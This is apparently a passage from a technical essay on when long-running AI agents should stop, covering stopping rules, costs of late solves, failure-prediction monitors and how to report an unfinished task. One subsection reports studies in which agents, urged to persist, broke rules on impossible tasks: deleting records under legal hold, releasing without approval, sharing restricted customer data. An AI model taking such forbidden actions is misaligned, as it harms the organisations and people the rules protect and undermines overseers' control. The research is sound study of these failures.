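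Splitting a task into stages may become unnecessary as models improve. Anthropic's builder worked in stages with Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.6, it worked coherently for over two hours without stages, in a run that took about four hours and cost $124 in total. Anthropic kept the planner because the builder attempted less without one. Anthropic also kept the evaluator, which still found missing features, but concluded that separate checking was worth the cost only for work the model couldn't yet do reliably alone.

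## When stopping is the right decision

Saved states and good notes make it easier to resume a run, but some runs should still end before the task is finished. Each hour without success is some evidence that the agent can't complete the task, and a short calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

### A stopping rule

Suppose an agent can solve 60% of the tasks it receives and has a 30% chance per hour of finishing a solvable one. Its chance of finishing a given task in the first hour is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%.

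Three hours pass without success. Either the task is solvable and the agent failed three times anyway, which has probability 0.6 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.206, or the task is unsolvable, which has probability 0.4. The chance that it is solvable is now

*0.206 / (0.206 + 0.4) ≈ 34%*

and the chance of success in the next hour is 0.34 × 0.3, or about 10%.

A progress signal changes these numbers. Suppose that by the third hour, 80% of solvable tasks and 30% of unsolvable ones produce some sign of progress, such as a difficult test that starts to pass. If the agent sees the sign, the chance that the task is solvable becomes (0.206 × 0.8) / (0.206 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3), or 58%, and the chance of success in the next hour rises to 17%. If the agent looks for the sign and finds none, the two figures fall to 13% and 4%, a larger drop than another three failed hours would cause.

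The agent should continue while the expected value of the next hour exceeds its cost. If a finished task is worth $500 and an hour costs $40, the agent should continue only if it has more than an 8% chance of finishing in the next hour.

| Failed hours so far | Chance the task is solvable | Chance of success in the next hour | Expected value of the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 18% | $90 |
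| 1 | 51% | 15% | $77 |
| 2 | 42% | 13% | $64 |
| 3 | 34% | 10% | $51 |
| 4 | 26% | 7.9% | $39.70 |

Without other evidence, the agent stops after four hours. If it sees the sign of progress at three hours, it should continue until it has worked for seven hours without success. If it checks for the sign and doesn't find it, it should stop immediately.

Looking only one hour ahead can make an agent stop too soon, because an hour of work may produce information as well as a chance of success. Suppose the agent has failed for four hours and can't look for the sign until the end of the fifth. The fifth hour loses about 30 cents if we count only its chance of success. But if the sign then appears, the agent can profitably work for up to two more hours, and counting that possibility makes the fifth hour worth about $10 more than it costs. Looking for the sign early, before most of the money is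 spent, would be better still.

The rule also assumes that an agent is equally likely to finish a solvable task in any given hour, which is wrong for a task with many stages. If the weather pipeline needs six half-hour repairs, not finishing in the first hour is no evidence that the task is unsolvable, though completing no repairs in that hour would be. For such tasks, it makes more sense to apply the rule to the next stage than to the whole task.

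### What late solves cost

The prices in this example are invented, but Li and colleagues estimated real ones for version 2.0 of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. Between 83% and 99% of each model's spending went to tasks it never solved. Over all models, spending and solves fell in different hours:

| Hour | Share of spending | Share of solves | Cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18% | 58% | $90 |
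| Second | 31% | 21% | about $430 |
| Third | 51% | 21% | $708 |

The cost per solve was about eight times as high in the third hour as in the first. Fewer runs succeed late, and each step costs more because the harness resends a growing history. Li and colleagues used list prices without the discount providers give for recently processed text, so the true ratio is probably smaller.

The stopping rule should use each model's own prices and record, because the models differ widely. If a solved task is worth $500, a rule based on these averages would stop every run after two hours. GPT-6 Astra cost $397 per task and accounted for about 55% of the spending by all 15 models, but it contributed only two of the roughly 80 solves that came after the first hour. Hunyuan hy4 cost $3.71 per task and solved many tasks late. Each solve cost $838 with Astra and $19 with hy4. An evaluator who wanted to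 save money would have stopped Astra after an hour and left hy4 running.

Astra spent an average of $664 on each task it failed and $101 on each one it solved. Some of the money spent on failed tasks was unavoidable, because saving it would have required someone to recognize in time which tasks Astra would fail.

### Work after the answer is right

Agents sometimes keep spending after they have succeeded. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software, and ran the hidden tests on intermediate versions of the code. For one model, Qwen3.6-27B, stopping each successful run as soon as its code was correct would have saved 39% of the total cost. With perfect hindsight, immediately abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeeded would have saved another 36%.

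An agent can run its own tests, so it has some chance of recognising when a job is finished. But Qwen ran an average of 18 more commands after its tests first passed. In a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent, this extra work accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs, and in at least 80% of them the agent then submitted the version it had before the extra work. In another harness, SWE-agent, the extra work accounted for 66% of the cost.

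Yang and colleagues tested a rule that stops a run once the agent's tests have passed twice on the same version. On 386 new runs, the rule saved 23% of the cost and lowered the success rate by 1.0 point, though the uncertainty was too large to rule out a loss of more than 2 points. When the agent's tests passed, the work still failed the hidden tests about 30% of the time.

The researchers split the effect on the success rate into three factors:

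*change in success rate = −r · u · δ*

Here *r* is the share of runs that the rule stops, *u* is the share of those in which the agent would later have changed its code, and *δ* is the share of such changes that turn a failure into a success, minus the share that turn a success into a failure. If a rule stops half of all runs, the agent would later have changed its code in a fifth of those, and *δ* is 0.1, the loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one percentage point.

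The same early-stopping rule lowered Qwen's success rate by 2.8 points in SWE-agent but only 0.3 points in mini-SWE-agent, because Qwen changed its code after the stopping point in 40% of SWE-agent runs and 10% of mini-SWE-agent runs. Each change was about equally useful in both harnesses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke working code more often than it repaired faulty code, so stopping it early raised its success rate by 0.9 points.

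Asking the agent whether to stop did not help much. When the researchers asked at the first passing test whether to submit, it agreed in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases, although most of the versions it kept working on already passed the hidden tests. Training worked better. Long training examples may teach a model to keep correcting finished work, so Yang and colleagues trained Qwen on its own runs, cut off where the tests had passed twice. This reduced costs by 30% and the success rate by 1.2 percentage points. But when they cut the runs at random earlier commands instead, the model learned to give up and solved 2.2% of its tasks, so an agent trained to stop needs to learn what evidence justifies stopping.

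### Predicting how a run will end

Recognising a run that will never succeed is harder. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether agents can do this themselves. At every turn of a recorded run, the model was asked how much more budget it would need, and it could answer that the task was impossible. In failed runs, the models still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone, and they tended to answer "impossible" only in the last fifth. Stopping whenever the model gave that answer saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Savings that large presumably come from the runs in which the model answered "impossible" early.

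Others use a separate predictor. Yao and colleagues use their rubric scores for unfinished coding runs in a method called Contextual Early Reward. The harness starts several runs on a task, pauses them after a fixed number of steps, and scores them all. It continues the most promising runs, then completes one of them.

With Nemotron 3 Ultra and a pause after 20 steps, the new method solved 64.8% of tasks. The best competing method, which completed all eight runs before choosing, solved 63.4%. The new method used 84.7% fewer tokens. With Qwen3.6-27B, it did slightly better than the best competitor and used 25.8% fewer tokens.

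These savings are relative to completing eight runs per task. The method still uses more tokens than a single ordinary run. With Nemotron, it used only about a quarter more, and its solve rate was 6 points higher. With Qwen, it used about six times as many tokens for a similar gain.

Yao and colleagues also used the scores in training. They stopped each run at 40 steps and rewarded the model according to the run's score instead of its final result. The resulting model solved 51.6% of test tasks, compared with 49.7% for a model trained on complete runs, and its training used 52.7% fewer tokens. The token comparison excludes the completed runs that a stronger model used to write the rubrics.

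Such scores are useful even though they predict success only modestly better than guessing. Yao and colleagues suggest that success can be predicted early because agents mostly make small corrections. An agent may open a more relevant file after a failed search, but it rarely abandons a wrong idea about what caused the bug.

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) presents Precog-RM, a predictor that doesn't need a language model to judge each run. It converts every action and observation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small network then learns to place runs of the same task close together if they end the same way. For a new task, Precog-RM needs a few completed runs, some successful and some not. It predicts that an unfinished run will end the same way as the group it is closer to.

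Precog-RM stops a run early only when its confidence in its prediction reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 90%, it stopped 45% of runs on a customer-service benchmark, predicted the outcome correctly for 84% of those, and saved 20% of all steps. Lowering the threshold to 80% roughly doubled the savings but reduced accuracy to 74%. On a medical benchmark, its predictions were close to chance, and it let most runs continue.

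Gill and colleagues then used Precog-RM during reinforcement learning, with its predicted outcome as the reward for each run it stopped. Ordinary training raised a model's success rate from 20.8% to 35.0%. One version with Precog-RM used 47.3% less computing and reached 31.9%, and the gap from ordinary training is within the variation between training runs. A looser version used 63.0% less computing but reached only 28.3%, about half the usual improvement.

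### Comparing with the best result so far

When an agent makes several attempts, an unfinished one is worth continuing only if it might beat the best result already saved. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GainCtrl*, turned this into a practical stopping rule. Let *r* be the best saved score and *Y* the score the current attempt would reach if it continued. The expected gain, given the history *h*, is

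*g(h, r) = E[max(Y − r, 0) | h]*

At set points during the run, the controller estimates how much the current attempt is likely to improve on the best saved score, on average, and stops the attempt if the estimate is no higher than a threshold. Suppose the best saved score is 0.6 and the current attempt has a 20% chance of reaching 0.9 and an 80% chance of reaching 0.5. The agent keeps the higher of the saved and new scores, so the expected gain is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, even though the attempt's average score of 0.58 is below the saved score.

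Zhao and colleagues chose thresholds that reduced quality by at most 2% on one set of tasks, then tested them on others. With up to 15 attempts per task, the controller saved between 37% and 73% of the tokens. Quality fell by 1% to 4.5%, exceeding the 2% limit in six of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. These attempts lasted at most 30 steps, so the thresholds might transfer even less well to runs that take hours.

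### When a monitor pays for itself

Predictors cost money to run and sometimes stop runs that would have succeeded. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, derive a condition for when they are worthwhile. Let *g* be the share of running costs that early stopping avoids, *m* the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and *r* the share of successful runs that it wrongly stops. The cost per success is then multiplied by

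*(1 − g + m) / (1 − r)*

Stopping runs early lowers the cost per success only if *g* is greater than *m + r*, where *g* is the share of running costs avoided, *m* is the cost of monitoring as a share of the original total, and *r* is the share of successes lost. In one test, Claude Opus 5 judged coding runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was the best predictor in the study and avoided 16.0% of the running costs, but its judgments cost 44.9% of the original total. Because 4.3% of the successes were also lost, each remaining success cost about 35% more.

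Liang and colleagues instead trained small models on completed runs to estimate the probability of failure from the last three actions and their results. On GPT-5.6 Luna's SWE-bench Verified runs, this monitor wrongly stopped 1.0% of the successful runs and lowered the cost per success by 4.5%. With the same threshold on SWE-bench Pro, it wrongly stopped 40 of the 144 successful runs (27.8%), perhaps partly because longer runs go through more checks. The cost per success still fell by 24.2%.

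A monitor can therefore lower the cost per success and still be a bad choice. On SWE-bench Verified, the 425 runs cost $28.44 without a monitor and produced 306 successes. The monitor saved about $1.55 in total but lost three of those successes, so it saved about 50 cents for each one lost. A company that always has more tasks to run could spend the $1.55 on new ones and expect about 17 more successes. Someone who needed those three bugs fixed would have been better off without the monitor.

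Average accuracy is a poor guide to how good a stopping policy is, because some mistakes do more damage than others. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), a paper on when agents should stop adding tools, proves that a policy's total loss is the sum of its wrong choices, each weighted by the loss it causes, and uses these weights to train its own policy. A predictor that is right 95% of the time can still lose money if its mistakes fall on the most valuable runs.

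### Runs that would have recovered

Late successes are the most at risk of being stopped, because they look like failures for the longest time. On SWE-bench Pro, StopLoss caught 43.5% of the failures. Suppose a monitor with the same error rates made one decision on each of the roughly 1,030 runs in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 that were unsolved after an hour. It would stop about 413 runs that would have failed anyway and 22 of the roughly 80 that later succeeded. If the stopped runs cost as much as the others, this would save about 35% of all spending and lose 12% of the solves. A monitor that caught half of the failures and wrongly stopped one in ten of the late successes would save 38% and lose 4%.

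In the worked example, an alarm with the Pro error rates would be only slightly stronger evidence than one more failed hour. It would justify checking a run more closely, but would rarely be enough reason to end a valuable one.

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Doomed from the Start* that repeated checks increase the risk of stopping a run that would have succeeded, because the run has to pass every one. If each of six checks passes 98% of successful runs and their mistakes are independent, only 89% pass all six. Their method sets a minimum share of successful runs to keep overall and divides the permitted losses among the checks. It predicts failure from the numerical activity inside the model, which was informative earlier than the agent's visible behaviour. In its best case, the method saved 60.2% of tokens with a target of keeping 90% of successful runs, and 45.0% with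 a target of 95%. The agents were small models doing short tasks of at most 20 rounds.

Guaranteeing that a monitor keeps most successful runs also takes a lot of data. Even if the monitor wrongly stops none of *n* successful test runs, Ruan and colleagues can certify with 95% confidence only that it keeps at least 0.05^(1/n) of successes. Certifying 99% takes 299 successful runs. Astra solved 37 tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, which would support a guarantee of at most 92%.

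Once a monitor is in use, its mistakes can also go unnoticed, because a stopped run leaves no record of whether it would have recovered. These mistakes could do more damage in training, where a false prediction of failure teaches the model to avoid an approach that was working. Letting a random share of runs finish regardless of their scores would reveal such errors. Gill and colleagues tried something similar, completing 4 of every 16 runs, which reduced the compute savings from about 36% to 25% at the same threshold.

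### Tasks that can't be completed within the rules

In the cases discussed so far, an unnecessary hour has cost only money. Persistence can do harm when a task is impossible unless the agent breaks a rule, because more time won't help it succeed legitimately and each further attempt is another opportunity to do something it shouldn't. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out that such tasks are useful for testing because any reported success must involve an unintended shortcut.

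Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, a study from NAVER AI Lab, gave agents three tasks of this kind:

- reducing the size of a record store when the only way to reach the target is to delete records under a legal hold
- releasing a new version of a program without the required approval
- sending a partner a customer list that includes people whose data the company may not share

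The task's own documents contained the rule, and the agent could always stop and report the problem without changing anything protected. Programs checked the final state for violations, so no language model had to judge the agent's behaviour.

The researchers varied the instructions to persist and the behavior of a simulated user. A persistence prompt told the agent to see the task through, and the harness sent up to six reminders when it tried to stop. In some conditions, a simulated user could also reply whenever the agent completed a step of its plan or tried to stop. The user either stayed silent, agreed, expressed trust and told the agent to handle it, or asked why the agent was confident in what it had just done. Each of four models made 48 attempts in each of six conditions.

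The persistence prompt doubled violations across the four models, from 29.2% to 58.3%. The rate rose for every model.

| Condition | Three open models | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No user, no persistence prompt | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| No user, persistence prompt | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| Prompt, silent user | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Prompt, agreeing user | 48.6% | 6.2% |
| Prompt, trusting user | 65.3% | 6.2% |
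| Prompt, questioning user | 41.7% | 2.1% |

With a questioning user, violations fell almost to the level without the prompt. Lee and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between this user and the other three combined, with whom violations averaged 53.7% for the open models. But much of that difference comes from the trusting user. Violations were only 5.5 points lower with the questioning user than with the silent one, which could be due to chance. They were about 20 points lower with a silent user than with no user, although the silent user contributed nothing. The conditions with a user added pauses and one request for approval, which may have caused much of the reduction.

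The results also come from only three tasks, so they show the direction of the effect much more reliably than its general size. Of Luna's 13 violations with the persistence prompt and no user, 11 came from the record store. Luna never broke the rule about releases in any condition, while the open models broke it in 66.7% of attempts even without the prompt.

Telling models to record the basis for each decision also reduced violations. In three of the models working alone with the persistence prompt, the rate fell from 51.4% to 35.4%, compared with 25.0% with a questioning user. One of the three, gpt-oss-20b, kept the notes but broke the rules as often as before.

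The same persistence prompt was useful when a task had a legitimate solution. Lee and colleagues tested the open models on ten difficult optimization problems, in which an agent can keep looking for a better answer. With the prompt, agents made 2.5 times as many tool calls and submitted a valid solution in 78.9% of attempts, up from 60.0%. Average solution quality rose from 0.628 to 0.780. The researchers attribute the gain to more checking rather than better searching. Most of the gain came from the reminders, and reminders after the fourth brought no further improvement.

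The prompt to keep going is the same whether the agent has hit a bug or lacks an approval. A safer harness would limit how many times it sends the prompt, and wouldn't send it when the agent reports that a rule prevents it from continuing.

The problem also arises outside experiments. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a long-running model's persistence led to unwanted actions during internal use, and that the company paused access and added safeguards before restoring limited access.

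### How to stop well

What an agent should report depends on why it can't finish. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) distinguishes three situations:

| Situation | When the evidence appears | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Something the task requires is missing or unsupported | At the start | Stop and identify what is missing |
| The requirements conflict or are too vague | At the start | Stop and point out the conflict or ambiguity |
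| The input looks usable but hides an obstacle | During the work | Stop on finding the obstacle and identify it |

An early suspicion that a task is impossible isn't always enough to justify stopping. In *CURA* (2026), a system for agents that operate computers, if a task looks impossible, the planner must give a reason but still writes a plan. The agent then attempts the plan and confirms that the task is impossible only if the attempt can't succeed. This guards against giving up on a false assumption, provided the attempt is harmless and within the rules.

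Suppose the weather pipeline can't fetch data from station 31 because the service's access to that station has expired, and the agent isn't allowed to renew it. After repairing everything else, the agent should stop and report:

- **What it did.** The pipeline now reads the other 39 stations. The averages match hand calculations for three of them, including the day of the clock change.
- **What blocks the rest.** Station 31's server has rejected the service's login since 3 March. The report includes the error message and the command that produces it.
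- **What it needs.** Someone with authority has to renew the access. One further command, which the report gives, will then add the missing station to the table.

The report should also mention what the agent left untested and any failed attempts the next person might repeat. The evidence is important because the agent may be wrong about the obstacle. The agent that blamed corrupt data from station 17 could have quoted line 212, and a reader would have seen that "none" was just a missing value. A mistaken stop then delays the task by a few minutes instead of ending it.

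Binary reward gives zero to an agent that stops without finishing, even if it reports the reason excellently. An evaluator could instead give 1 for finishing, 0.2 for an honest report and 0 for a false claim or a rule violation. An agent that cared only about this score would do better to stop whenever its chance of finishing fell below 20%, so the credit could also encourage agents to quit hard tasks that they had, say, a 15% chance of solving. If the evaluator deliberately makes a task impossible, it knows the true obstacle and can give the credit only to agents that identify it. Mixing impossible tasks with solvable ones, as *Agentic Self-Awareness* does, prevents an agent from scoring well by always stopping or always continuing.
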